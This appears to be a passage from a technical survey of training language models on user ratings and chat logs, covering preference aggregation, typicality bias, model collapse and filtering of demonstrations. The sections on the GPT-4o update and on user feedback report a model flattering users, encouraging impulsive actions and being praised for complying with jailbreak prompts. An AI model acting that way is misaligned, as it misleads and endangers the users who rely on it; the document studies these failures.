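Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when preferences depend on something that the reward model doesn't receive as input, which they call hidden context. A rater's expertise is usually hidden in this sense. They proved that, with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the learned scores put answers in the same order as a voting rule called Borda count:

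$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a,b).$$

Here $A$ is the set of possible answers and $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons in which $a$ beats $b$. An answer's rank depends on its average win rate against all the alternatives.

This rule can favour a safe answer over one that most users prefer. Suppose three of five users rank an unusual answer first, a safe one second and a sloppy one last. The other two rank the safe answer first, the sloppy one second and the unusual one last. The unusual answer beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it wins 60% of its comparisons. The safe answer wins 40% of its comparisons with the unusual one and 100% with the sloppy one, an average of 70%, so the reward model gives it the highest score. If the developer had left the sloppy answer out of the comparisons, the unusual one would have come first.

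Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information lowers satisfaction by one point for 80% of users and raises it by 50 points for the other 20%. Including it raises average satisfaction by 9.2 points, but four comparisons in five favour leaving it out, so a reward model trained on them will score answers without it higher.

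Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They also showed that Borda count in effect replaces how much each person values an answer with that answer's percentile among the alternatives. An answer that saves an expert a week of work and one that is only slightly better than a set of dull alternatives would both count as close to the 100th percentile.

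This isn't always harmful. If people's disagreements are random noise that affects every answer in the same way, the reward model ranks answers by their average benefit. Ignoring how strongly people feel also limits the influence of a small group with extreme demands, an influence that Siththaranjan and colleagues recognise could be dangerous.

Their proposed remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on Anthropic's public preference data, where raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's restrictions. A version of their model that judged each answer by the bottom of its range preferred the harmful answer for 13.4%. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared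 with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

In the medical example, judging each answer by the group that likes it least would select the correct answer, because 60% of non-experts approve of it, while only 10% of experts approve of the wrong one. But the same rule would reject a joke that most people love and a tenth find offensive. It can protect users from answers that some of them have good reason to dislike, while making the model's answers blander.

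### The preference for familiar text

Raters also seem to like text that resembles what they have read before. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They measured how typical an answer is by the log-probability that a base model gives it. (A base model has learned to predict a large body of text but has not yet had training on instructions or ratings.) Their formula for the reward is

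$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model's probability and $\epsilon$ is noise. Typicality bias means that $\alpha$ is above zero.

To estimate $\alpha$, they used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether raters found the more typical answer more helpful. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 using the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5, both with a standard error of 0.07. When an answer was one standard deviation more typical than the other, its odds of being rated more helpful were multiplied by 1.42 to 1.47, which would raise a 50% chance to about 59%.

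Zhang and colleagues also tested four other datasets with five base models, and the preferred answer was the more typical one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. The effect was smallest in a set of human judgements of summaries, at 51.6% to 56.4%. These results are weaker evidence, because the researchers couldn't match the answers for correctness, and GPT-4 labelled one of the datasets. Even the HelpSteer result may partly reflect a reasonable preference for clarity, since equally correct answers can differ in clarity and clear writing is probably more predictable.

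A modest bias can have a large effect once a developer trains against it. Reinforcement learning on ratings usually includes a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the base model. With that penalty, the best policy under the formula above is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

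Among equally useful answers, this is the same as sampling complete answers from the base model at temperature $1/\gamma$. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, three equally good jokes with base probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% end up at 78%, 20% and 2%. A better answer can still overtake a more typical one, but it needs a bigger advantage. With $\alpha = \beta$, the required difference in usefulness is twice what it would be without the bias. (The estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 can't go straight into this formula, because Zhang and colleagues averaged log-probabilities per token and the formula uses whole answers.)

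In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples of this loss of variety, five separate requests for a joke about cars produced the same joke about a fork in the road. When they asked for several jokes and the probability of each, the model gave five different ones. In creative writing, this kind of prompt increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, so training had evidently not erased the less typical answers.

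Ratings may not be the only cause. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which variety survived supervised fine-tuning but fell during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It also cites another that traced an open model's frequent use of lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some model families lose most of their variety during supervised fine-tuning and others during preference optimisation, and that some models are more varied than the text they are meant to match. Typicality bias probably contributes, but its share of the effect likely differs from model to model.

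### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. On the night of 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

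OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, reports that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had also changed memory and the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that user ratings had probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

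OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the tests it ran did not detect the problem. The new version scored well on standard test sets, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But A/B tests use measures such as thumbs ratings and users' preferences between answers, so a model trained to please raters would be expected to do well on them. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

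OpenAI afterwards said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics are good. It also planned to offer an optional early-testing phase for some releases and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. The company described its diagnosis as an early assessment and did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The episode is good evidence that approval ratings can contribute to flattery, but it doesn't show how much of this flattery they caused.

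Flattery is a different problem from typicality bias, which reduces the variety of answers. It shows up when the model endorses a bad plan or a false claim. The GPT-4o update moved the model away from its usual behaviour and towards praise that even its users found excessive. If almost everyone slightly prefers an answer with a compliment, training on a reward model can increase the compliments beyond anything in the log. Asking for five answers with probabilities may help with typicality bias, but all five could be flattering.

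Later work on public logs found that praise can also reward compliance with harmful requests. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared prompts whose answers drew praise with randomly chosen ones. In both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, the praised answers followed slightly more toxic prompts. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, these prompts were also the lowest in quality, and many came from users encouraging a model to break its restrictions. In WildChat, they were the highest in quality, perhaps because users there praised good answers to demanding requests.

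Liu and colleagues then trained two small models to favour praised answers and avoid criticised ones. Vicuna-7B's MT-bench score barely changed from 6.09. Its score on WildBench, a harder set of real user requests, fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS-Chat-1M feedback and to 24.3 with WildChat feedback. Mistral-7B started with a much lower MT-bench score of 3.09, which rose to 3.88 with LMSYS-Chat-1M feedback and to 5.08 with WildChat feedback. This kind of feedback can help a weak model, but in these experiments it didn't reliably improve a better one.

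### Users as judges of their own requests

A reasonable reply is that users know best what they wanted. Cai and Li (2025) argue in *Users as Annotators* that hired raters increasingly face prompts on unfamiliar topics, while the users who wrote them understand the subject. This is convincing for programmers judging whether a function fits their own codebase, and for matters of taste or format, but less so for factual questions, which people often ask because they don't know the answer.

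Cai and Li accept that many users click carelessly, and propose a way to detect it. The chatbot shows each user pairs of answers from two models, one stronger than the other. Let $\mu$ be the share of comparisons that the stronger model wins across the population, and let $\eta_j$, between 0 and 1, be user $j$'s attentiveness. The user then picks the stronger model's answer with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta_j\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

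A fully attentive user picks the stronger model with probability $\mu$. If $\mu$ is 0.74, that is about 37 times in 50, compared with about 25 for someone clicking at random. An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness from their choices, and the developer discards the labels of users who score low. The method needs some outside information about $\mu$, because attentive users judging two similar models can make the same choices as careless users judging two very different ones.

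Cai and Li tested this with 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each. Keeping the most attentive 80% raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version by 1 to 6 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the mix of users. When both answers came from the same model, filtering made no difference to the win rate. The simulated users either followed a reward model's judgement or chose at random, so the experiment shows that the method can detect users who choose at random but doesn't test whether it can identify experts.

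The medical example suggests that the filter could remove experts. Suppose every question in a log is like that one, and one model gives the plausible wrong answers while the other gives the correct ones. Each rater picks the answer they approve of, or tosses a coin if they approve of both or neither. Non-experts pick the wrong answer 60% of the time and experts 7.5% of the time, so the wrong answer wins about 55% of comparisons overall. If the developer estimates $\mu$ from these choices, the model giving wrong answers appears stronger. The experts choose the other model so often that their best-fitting attentiveness is zero, and the filter discards them. Cai and Li suggest estimating $\mu$ from a few dozen comparisons labelled by engineers or language experts. If medical experts labelled that sample instead, the filter would keep the experts and discard the non-experts.

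## How repeated training on a model's own logs removes rare behaviour

If a filter discards expert ratings, the company trains and deploys a worse model. That model writes the answers in the next log, so the version trained on that log inherits the damage. Even without a bad filter, a chat log consists largely of model output, so a model trained on it learns from its own behaviour or its predecessor's. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called the possible result model collapse, in which successive models first lose the rare parts of the original data and may eventually produce output with little variety and little resemblance to that data. Later work found that keeping the original data usually prevents the worst of this, though rare behaviour can still disappear.

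### One cycle

Suppose a company deploys version 1 of a chatbot, stores a month of conversations, trains version 2 to imitate the answers, and deploys that. The prompts in the second month's log are new, but the answers come from version 2, which learned from version 1. If version 1 asked a clarifying question in one answer out of 1,000, version 2 can learn to do this from the log only if the log contains some examples, and imitation alone doesn't push it to ask more often.

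Sampling at low temperature makes rare answers disappear much faster because it favours common answers, and every training cycle adds to that bias. *ForTIFAI* (2025) describes this bias as one of the causes of drift. Suppose version 1 has learned to give one answer 90% of the time and another 10%. At temperature 0.5, the second answer makes up 1.2% of the log. If version 2 learns that share and is sampled at the same temperature, the answer appears in its log about once in 6,600 records.

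Companies still have good reasons to retrain often. *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a system that suggests opening messages and learns from slices of recent user data, each covering about a week. Models trained on newer slices scored higher, but the latest ranking model produced the scores, so the test partly measured how well each version matched that ranking model.

### The arithmetic of sampling loss

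Sampling at temperature 1 doesn't favour common answers, but it can still lose rare ones because a log is a finite sample. A behaviour with frequency 1 in 1,000 is absent from a sample of 1,000 records with probability

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in those records would never produce the behaviour again. A neural network might, because it generalises from similar records, and a fine-tuned model may retain the behaviour from earlier training. In a log of a million records, the behaviour would appear about 1,000 times and almost certainly survive. A behaviour with a frequency of 1 in a million would then have the same 37% chance of being absent from the log.

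Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated how this loss builds up when each model trains only on its predecessor's output. If a behaviour appears $\lambda$ times in the original data, its chance of surviving $k$ rounds is roughly

$$1 - e^{-\lambda g_k}, \qquad g_1 = 1, \quad g_{k+1} = 1 - e^{-g_k}.$$

For a large log that stays the same size, this gives:

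| Copies in the original log | Survives 1 round | 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | 86% |

A behaviour with ten times as many copies in the logs lasts for roughly ten times as many rounds of training. Its expected frequency stays the same, because its spread in a few runs offsets its disappearance in most. Shumailov and colleagues showed that if the process continues indefinitely, one outcome replaces all the others, and each outcome's chance of taking over equals its original frequency. A behaviour that started at 1 in 1,000 would therefore vanish in 999 runs out of 1,000.

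A similar loss affects quantities that vary continuously, such as the length of an answer. Suppose a developer fits a normal distribution to $n$ of its own samples by maximum likelihood, draws $n$ new samples from the fitted curve, and repeats. The fitted variance is the samples' average squared distance from their own mean, which lies closer to them than the true mean does. It therefore comes out slightly too small on average:

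$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_{k+1}^2 \mid \sigma_k^2] = \left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)\sigma_k^2.$$

With 100 samples per round, 100 rounds leave about 37% of the original variance on average. Estimating the variance by dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$, where $n$ is the number of samples per round, keeps the expected variance constant. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance in any single run still goes to zero, because each round multiplies it by a random factor. If the variance is equally likely to rise or fall by half, its average stays the same, but one rise and one fall together leave only 75% of it. Suresh and colleagues found that the number of rounds before collapse grows roughly in proportion to $n$.

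These toy models leave out most of what a language model does. They are most relevant to behaviour recorded only a handful of times, which can disappear even from a large log in the first few rounds.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a real language model, OPT-125M, a small open model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it continue every passage in the training set, and trained the next generation on the continuations. The model trained on the original text had a perplexity of 34 (lower means better prediction of real text). Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points in later generations trained without any of that text, but only slightly when the researchers kept a random 10% of it. They generated the continuations with beam search, which looks for likely text, so the experiment combined the loss of rare text through sampling with a bias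 towards common outputs.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories, had each model write a new dataset of the same size, and repeated the process. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on held-out stories rose with each round. When the new stories were added to the old ones, the error stayed level or fell. Replacing the old data with a synthetic set as large as the accumulated collection slowed the rise but didn't stop it, so the benefit came partly from having more text and partly from keeping the earlier data.

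They explained the difference with a linear model whose inputs are real but whose labels come from the previous model, much as a chat log pairs real prompts with model-written answers. With replacement, each round adds the same amount to the squared error, which grows without limit. With accumulation, the labels from round $i$ make up only $1/i$ of the data and add about $1/i^2$ as much error. The total stays bounded because

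$$1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \cdots = \tfrac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64.$$

A company that fine-tunes each version of its model on last month's log and discards earlier logs is replacing its data, even if the underlying model was first trained on human text. Keeping every log is safer, but it can preserve only the range of behaviour in the first log, which is GPT-3.5's range if GPT-3.5 wrote the answers.

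Average error is also a poor test of whether rare behaviour has survived. Suppose one request in 1,000 is of a rare type that is no harder than the rest. If the model's error on that type doubles, its average error rises by only 0.1%. In an experiment with images of faces, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that accumulation preserved broad variation such as gender, but details such as glasses seemed to disappear. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also reports that performance on rare entities deteriorates early.

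Some of the disagreement about model collapse comes from people defining the term differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in average error to the disappearance of rare data. They argued that a catastrophic decline is unlikely when developers add synthetic data to real data, but they expected some rare content to disappear and couldn't say how much. Their argument concerns pretraining on web-scale text. It is less reassuring for a fine-tuning set of 10,000 logged answers, which has far fewer copies of anything unusual, unless the developer deliberately protects rare records.

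*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation can prevent collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero, provided the samples are large enough. It also constructs artificial cases in which collapse happens arbitrarily quickly when the proof's assumptions fail. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds that a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, as long as the other model learns only from stable sources. Copying a fixed, stronger model is therefore safer than copying one that is itself part of a training loop.

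### Recent tests on language models

Sampling every text with the same random seed, a software setting, may have caused some of the fastest reported losses of diversity. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) trained StableLM-2-1.6B on its own text for three generations. When every request in every generation used the same seed, the share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15. Giving each request its own seed kept it at 0.999. The shared seed made the same words more likely to be sampled at the same positions in every text. Training then made those words more probable, and the next generation reused the same random draws. A published experiment with Gemma-2-27B, a much larger model, also appears to have used a shared seed to sample text.

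Separate seeds stopped the rapid repetition, but five of the eight models that Liu and Han tested still drifted slowly, and three became incoherent even though their text scored as diverse. A commercial chatbot presumably draws fresh random numbers for each conversation, so the slower drift is more relevant to ordinary logs.

*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) compared one model with groups of models that trained on their pooled output, using OPT-125M and GPT-2. The single model did best for the first few rounds, but groups of four had the lowest average perplexity over ten rounds. Different models probably lose different information, so mixing their logs gives some protection, but each model starts with less training data.

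### Choosing the best outputs each round

Curation changes the loop because each round no longer aims to copy the whole log. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied a loop in which a model generates several candidates, a person picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. If people choose from a very large number of candidates, the share of output $x$ after $t$ rounds is

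$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)},$$

where $p_0$ is the original distribution and $r$ is the reward that describes people's preferences. This is the same result as reinforcement learning with a penalty $\beta = 1/t$ for moving away from the original model, so the penalty in effect weakens every round.

This can make rare excellent behaviour common. If an answer starts as 1 in 1,000 outputs and its reward is one point higher than that of every other answer, it wins 73% of pairwise choices and makes up just over half of the output after seven rounds. But trivial preferences also compound. If two styles start out equally common and people choose one over the other 52.5% of the time, the preferred style makes up 99.3% of the output after 50 rounds.

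Ferbach and colleagues proved that expected reward rises towards its maximum while the variance of the reward vanishes. Their theory assumes unlimited samples, so outputs tied for the highest reward keep their relative shares. A real loop has limited samples and would also lose some of these outputs by chance. Selection also can't preserve behaviour that never appears among the candidates. *RefMix* (2026) gives the probability that a behaviour appears at least once among $N$ candidates as $1-(1-p)^N$, where $p$ is its probability in each candidate. With $p = 1/1000$ and eight candidates, that is 0.8%. Generating more candidates raises the chance but takes more compute.

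Mixing real data back in limits the loss. If the training set contains one part real data to $\lambda$ parts selected output ($\lambda$ here is a mixing weight, not a number of copies), every behaviour keeps at least $1/(1+\lambda)$ of its original frequency, or half in an equal mix, apart from sampling error. Ferbach and colleagues tested this on small images of ten kinds of object. When they selected images by a classifier's confidence, the proportions of the ten kinds became increasingly unequal, though this reward didn't favour any kind directly. With two parts real data to one part selected images, the proportions stayed roughly even and the reward still rose. They did not test a language model.

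*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) extends the theory to two models that train on each other's output. In this framework, more curation always helps a single model, but with two models it can make one or both fit their users' preferences less well. With enough real data, the two models still converge, though not necessarily to a good state.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) is the closest test of the full cycle with a language model. A 0.6-billion-parameter model attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop, and each night a small trainable add-on learned from the attempts a judge had accepted. Training also replayed the most recent lessons, so older ones faded out. Before any training, the model completed a purchase in 19% of test tasks. When the judge knew the true outcome, that rose to 99% within two weeks, and the average score rose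 from 13 to about 62 out of 100. One such run lasted a year and ended with a score of 61. The chosen products matched the requests no better than before, so curation had mainly turned finishing a purchase from an uncommon action into a routine one.

When the model judged its own attempts, it improved almost as quickly and then declined. In five runs of a year each, where it also received the user's reaction, the average score peaked at 52 around day 6, was back to 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5. Across 97 two-week runs, those with a higher share of failed attempts among the lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). These models collapsed because they learned to repeat failures, a different process from losing rare behaviour through sampling.

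Accurate lessons did not always keep scores from falling. With a later judge, which ignored unclear reactions, four of five runs stayed at 53 to 60 for two weeks but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Their lessons were still mostly correct, but few. In a customer-service test, even training on true successes lowered the overall score, possibly because the lessons covered some skills much more than others.

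Code models show a similar weakness. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) took four model families through five rounds of self-training and checked the code before each round, using either the model's own review or outside checks. Every family ended below its starting score on two programming tests. The checks affected how far the scores fell but didn't prevent the decline.

### What users add to the loop

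Real prompts help preserve the range of questions, but they don't supply good answers that the model can no longer give. OPT-125M continued real Wikipedia passages in every generation and still got worse. If version 2 no longer answers an unusual legal question well, a hundred more people asking it will add a hundred weak answers to the log.

Corrections can add new information when the user knows more than the model. A programmer's rewritten lines contain an answer the model didn't produce, and a test result can show whether the code works. A complaint often shows only that the answer failed, and few follow-ups show even that. Polite replies can also be misleading. In Kongsilp's customer-service test, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the system had completed their request, and 80% of the lessons came from failures where the customer had thanked the system.

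*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019) gives a rough estimate of how useful user feedback is for training a chatbot. A model trained on 20,000 examples of human conversation picked the right reply from 20 options 30.3% of the time. Adding 40,000 examples of user feedback raised this to 36.7% when all the feedback came from the original bot, and to 37.1% when half came from a retrained version. Adding 40,000 examples of human conversation instead would have raised it to 39.1%. Feedback thus provided about three quarters of the benefit of the same amount of new human data, and fresh feedback was slightly more useful than old.

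Users may also become less varied. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) reports early evidence that the range of concepts in people's value-related messages to a chatbot narrowed, and that it narrowed faster after model updates. Changes in who used the service could explain some of this. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulated writers who adapted to a shared model while the model adapted to them. Their diversity score fell from about 0.175 to 0.057, but stayed at 0.171 when each writer had a fully personalised model. The simulation assumes that people drift towards the model's style, so it shows how such drift would affect the prompts in later logs, but not how strong the drift is.

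## Selecting the best records and replacing weak answers

A developer who wants a model to do better than the average record can train only on the highest-scoring records, which is the simplest method, or keep the users' prompts and replace the answers. Filtering has roughly doubled the performance of imitation training in simulated robots whose logs mix good and bad attempts. The gains are smaller with instruction data for language models, and several published scoring methods do no better than choosing records at random.

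### The filtering pipeline

The developer first removes duplicates and automated traffic, then scores every remaining record, trains on those above a chosen threshold, and compares the resulting model with models trained on other versions of the data. The developer has to remove duplicates first because copies of a record tend to get the same score. For example, if the thousands of WildChat conversations that repeat the same jailbreak prompt scored well, they would take up almost 4% of a subset made from the top tenth of the collection.

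A stricter threshold gives better records but fewer of them. Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, a study of robot demonstrations, approximate the error after keeping $k$ of them as

$$\mathcal{E}(k) \approx \bar\sigma^2(k) + \frac{C\,d}{kT}.$$

The first term measures how much the actions in the remaining demonstrations vary in the same situation. The second is the error from limited data, where $d$ is the model's complexity, $T$ the number of steps in a demonstration and $C$ a constant. Suppose 100 demonstrations are careful, with a variance of 1, another 100 are erratic, with a variance of 4, and the second term equals $100/k$. Keeping all 200 gives an error of 2.5 + 0.5 = 3. Keeping only the 100 careful ones gives 1 + 1 = 2, but keeping only 25 of those gives 1 + 4 = 5, which is worse than not filtering. The formula also doesn't account for coverage, so a filter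 can lower this error by removing situations that the robot will later face.

The final comparison needs two controls. A model trained on the full data shows whether filtering improved results, and a model trained on a random subset of equal size shows whether the score selects better records than chance does. Kulkarni and colleagues ran both with a real robot arm. After training on all 200 demonstrations of pushing a block, the arm succeeded in 68% of trials. With 100 random demonstrations it averaged 59%, and with the 100 that scored best it reached 88%. Selecting by score therefore added 29 points over random selection and 20 over the full set. On a second task, picking up an object and placing it, the best-scoring half of 80 demonstrations and the full set both gave 76%, while a random half gave 55%. The score evidently identified better demonstrations there too, but the only benefit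 over using the full set was a smaller dataset.

Each of these success rates comes from 25 trials, so the 20-point gain over the full data in block-pushing means five more successful trials. That could partly be luck, though the best-scoring subsets also beat the random ones at 50 and 150 demonstrations.

### Where scores come from

| Source of the score | What the developer needs | Main limitation |
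|---|---|---|
| Task outcome | A recorded result, such as a passing test or a win | Cannot separate a clumsy success from an elegant one |
| Contributor skill | A rating or track record for each contributor | Keeps experts' bad days and drops novices' best work |
| Human review | Reviewers with enough time and knowledge | Too slow for millions of records |
| Trained classifier | Examples already labelled good or bad | May fail on records unlike those examples |
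| Language-model judge | A capable model and a written standard | Passes on the judge's own tastes |
| Effect on the trained model | A target task and extra computation | Estimates can be badly wrong |

Developers often combine these, using a score that takes little compute to shrink the log before applying one that takes more. *Agentic Instruction Data Selection* (2026) describes DataMaster, a language-model agent that turns a written request into a series of filters for subject, data type, quality, and how much the target model could learn from an example. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters sometimes performed better when trained on its small selections than on the full collection.

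A judge can favor examples for a reason as simple as length. Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *H-MSAE*, found that the published quality scorer they used gave short examples higher scores, so they set quotas for examples of different lengths.

Some scores are meant to measure an example's usefulness directly, by its effect on the trained model. LESS, a well-known method of this kind, uses gradients, the directions in which training on an example would push the model's parameters. It selects examples whose gradients suggest they would help with a chosen task. According to *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026), training on 5% of the data, chosen this way, worked as well as training on all of it.

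### Filtered behaviour cloning

The basic algorithm, filtered behaviour cloning, has four steps:

1. Give every record $i$ a score $s_i$. For a robot or a game, this is usually the total reward for the whole attempt.
2. Find the score $q$ that the top $k$% of records reach.
3. Discard every record with $s_i < q$. If the outcome is only success or failure, keep the successes.
4. Train on the remaining records by ordinary imitation.

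Bayes' rule explains why this can work even when no contributor is much good. If $p(a \mid s)$ is how often contributors take action $a$ in situation $s$, then among successful attempts the frequency becomes

$$p(a \mid s, \text{success}) = p(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}.$$

If contributors take an action 10% of the time and it triples the usual chance of success, it makes up 30% of the filtered data for that situation.

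Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Decision Transformer* with a small grid game in which the player must pick up a key in one room, cross a second and open a door in a third. Random moves succeed in 3.1% of games. A model trained to imitate 10,000 random games succeeded 1.6% of the time, while a model trained on only the successful games among them succeeded 95.1% of the time. Even with 1,000 random games, of which about 30 would have succeeded, the model trained on only the successful ones succeeded 69.9% of the time.

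They also tried several thresholds on simulated robots, which mostly had to run or hop. On a scale where an expert scores 100, imitating all the data gave an average of 39.5. Imitating the top 40% gave 49.4, the top 25% gave 52.7 and the top 10% gave 56.7.

Filtering failed on four Atari games, where the dataset had only 500,000 steps. On a scale where a professional player scores 100, imitating all the data scored 138.9 on Breakout and 85.2 on Pong, while imitating only the top 10% scored 28.5 and 2.5. A tenth of the data was evidently too little to learn the games from. Chen and colleagues also considered filtering unrealistic because finding the best threshold required testing each one in the environment. They used filtering as a baseline for their own model, which trains on all the data and receives each attempt's score as a label.

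Later work suggests that a threshold fixed in advance is often good enough. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, kept the top 10% throughout and tested three simulated robots on three kinds of data:

| Source of the data | Imitating everything | Imitating the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One mediocre policy | 53.9 | 60.8 |
| A policy's attempts while it was learning | 14.6 | 69.4 |
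| Half mediocre policy, half expert | 47.7 | 104.6 |

The gain is small when all the data came from one policy (a model or program that chooses actions) of steady skill, because its best attempts are not very different from its others. For one of the three robots, the score on this kind of data fell from 64.4 to 61.1, though that is well within the variation between runs. In the half-expert data, the top tenth is probably almost all expert attempts, so filtering comes close to imitating the expert alone.

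Omori and colleagues also kept only the successful attempts from two sets of poor robot-arm data, in which roughly one attempt in six seems to have succeeded. Training on these attempts alone raised the success rate from 46% to 94% at lifting a cube and from 45% to 84% at moving a can. Neither this study nor Chen and colleagues' included training on a random tenth of the data for comparison, but a random tenth would contain the same mixture of good and bad attempts as the whole, so it seems unlikely to double the score.

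### AlphaStar

DeepMind selected training games for AlphaStar, its 2019 program for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, first by player skill and then by both skill and outcome. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, reports that the model first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players rated above 3,500, the top 22%. The team then fine-tuned it on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. The model's win rate against the game's built-in "Elite" opponent, in matches where both sides played the Protoss race, rose from 87% to 96%.

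The order was probably important. Vinyals and colleagues wanted imitation to give the model a wide range of strategies, which 16,000 games by a small elite might not have provided. But they report no comparison with 16,000 random games from the first set, so some of the improvement could have come from further training alone.

Imitating winners also didn't make the model play as well as they did. Against human opponents, the fine-tuned versions for the game's three races had ratings between 3,544 and 3,947. This was better than 84% of players, but more than 2,000 points below the weakest winner in the fine-tuning data. One plausible explanation is that, over the thousands of actions in a StarCraft game, small mistakes led the model into positions that strong players seldom reach. Reinforcement learning later raised the ratings to between 5,835 and 6,275.

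### Demonstrations that all succeeded

Filtering by outcome doesn't help when every record is a success. People who teach a robot by remote control usually throw away failed demonstrations, but the remaining ones still differ in how well the robot can copy them. For example, a person may easily pick up a spoon by the edge of its head, but a robot imitating that grip often drops it.

Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, developed Demo-SCORE, which uses the robot's own attempts at a task to find such demonstrations. They train a policy on all the demonstrations, run it at several stages of training and record which attempts succeed. For each stage except the last, they train a small classifier to predict from the robot's position at any moment whether the attempt will succeed. They keep the classifier that best predicts the outcomes of attempts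 from the last stage, and use it to score each human demonstration by its average predicted chance of success. They then discard demonstrations that score below the average for the robot's own attempts and train again on the rest.

In a simulated task of fitting a square nut over a peg, filtering raised average success from 79.9% to 94.4% across six mixtures of human and scripted demonstrations. The filter removed between 16% and 67% of the data, depending on the mixture. Ten attempts per training stage worked almost as well as 100, giving 92.0% success. Without a separate stage for choosing the classifier, the average fell to 88.5%, because the classifier had learned peculiarities of the attempts it trained on.

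On four real tasks, with 40 to 120 demonstrations each, filtering raised success rates by 15 to 40 percentage points. With thirty trials per task, each success rate has a margin of error of up to about 15 points, but the average gain of almost 30 points is too large to attribute to chance. On a fifth, longer task, filling a cup with jellybeans and delivering it, the success rate rose from 0% to 20%.

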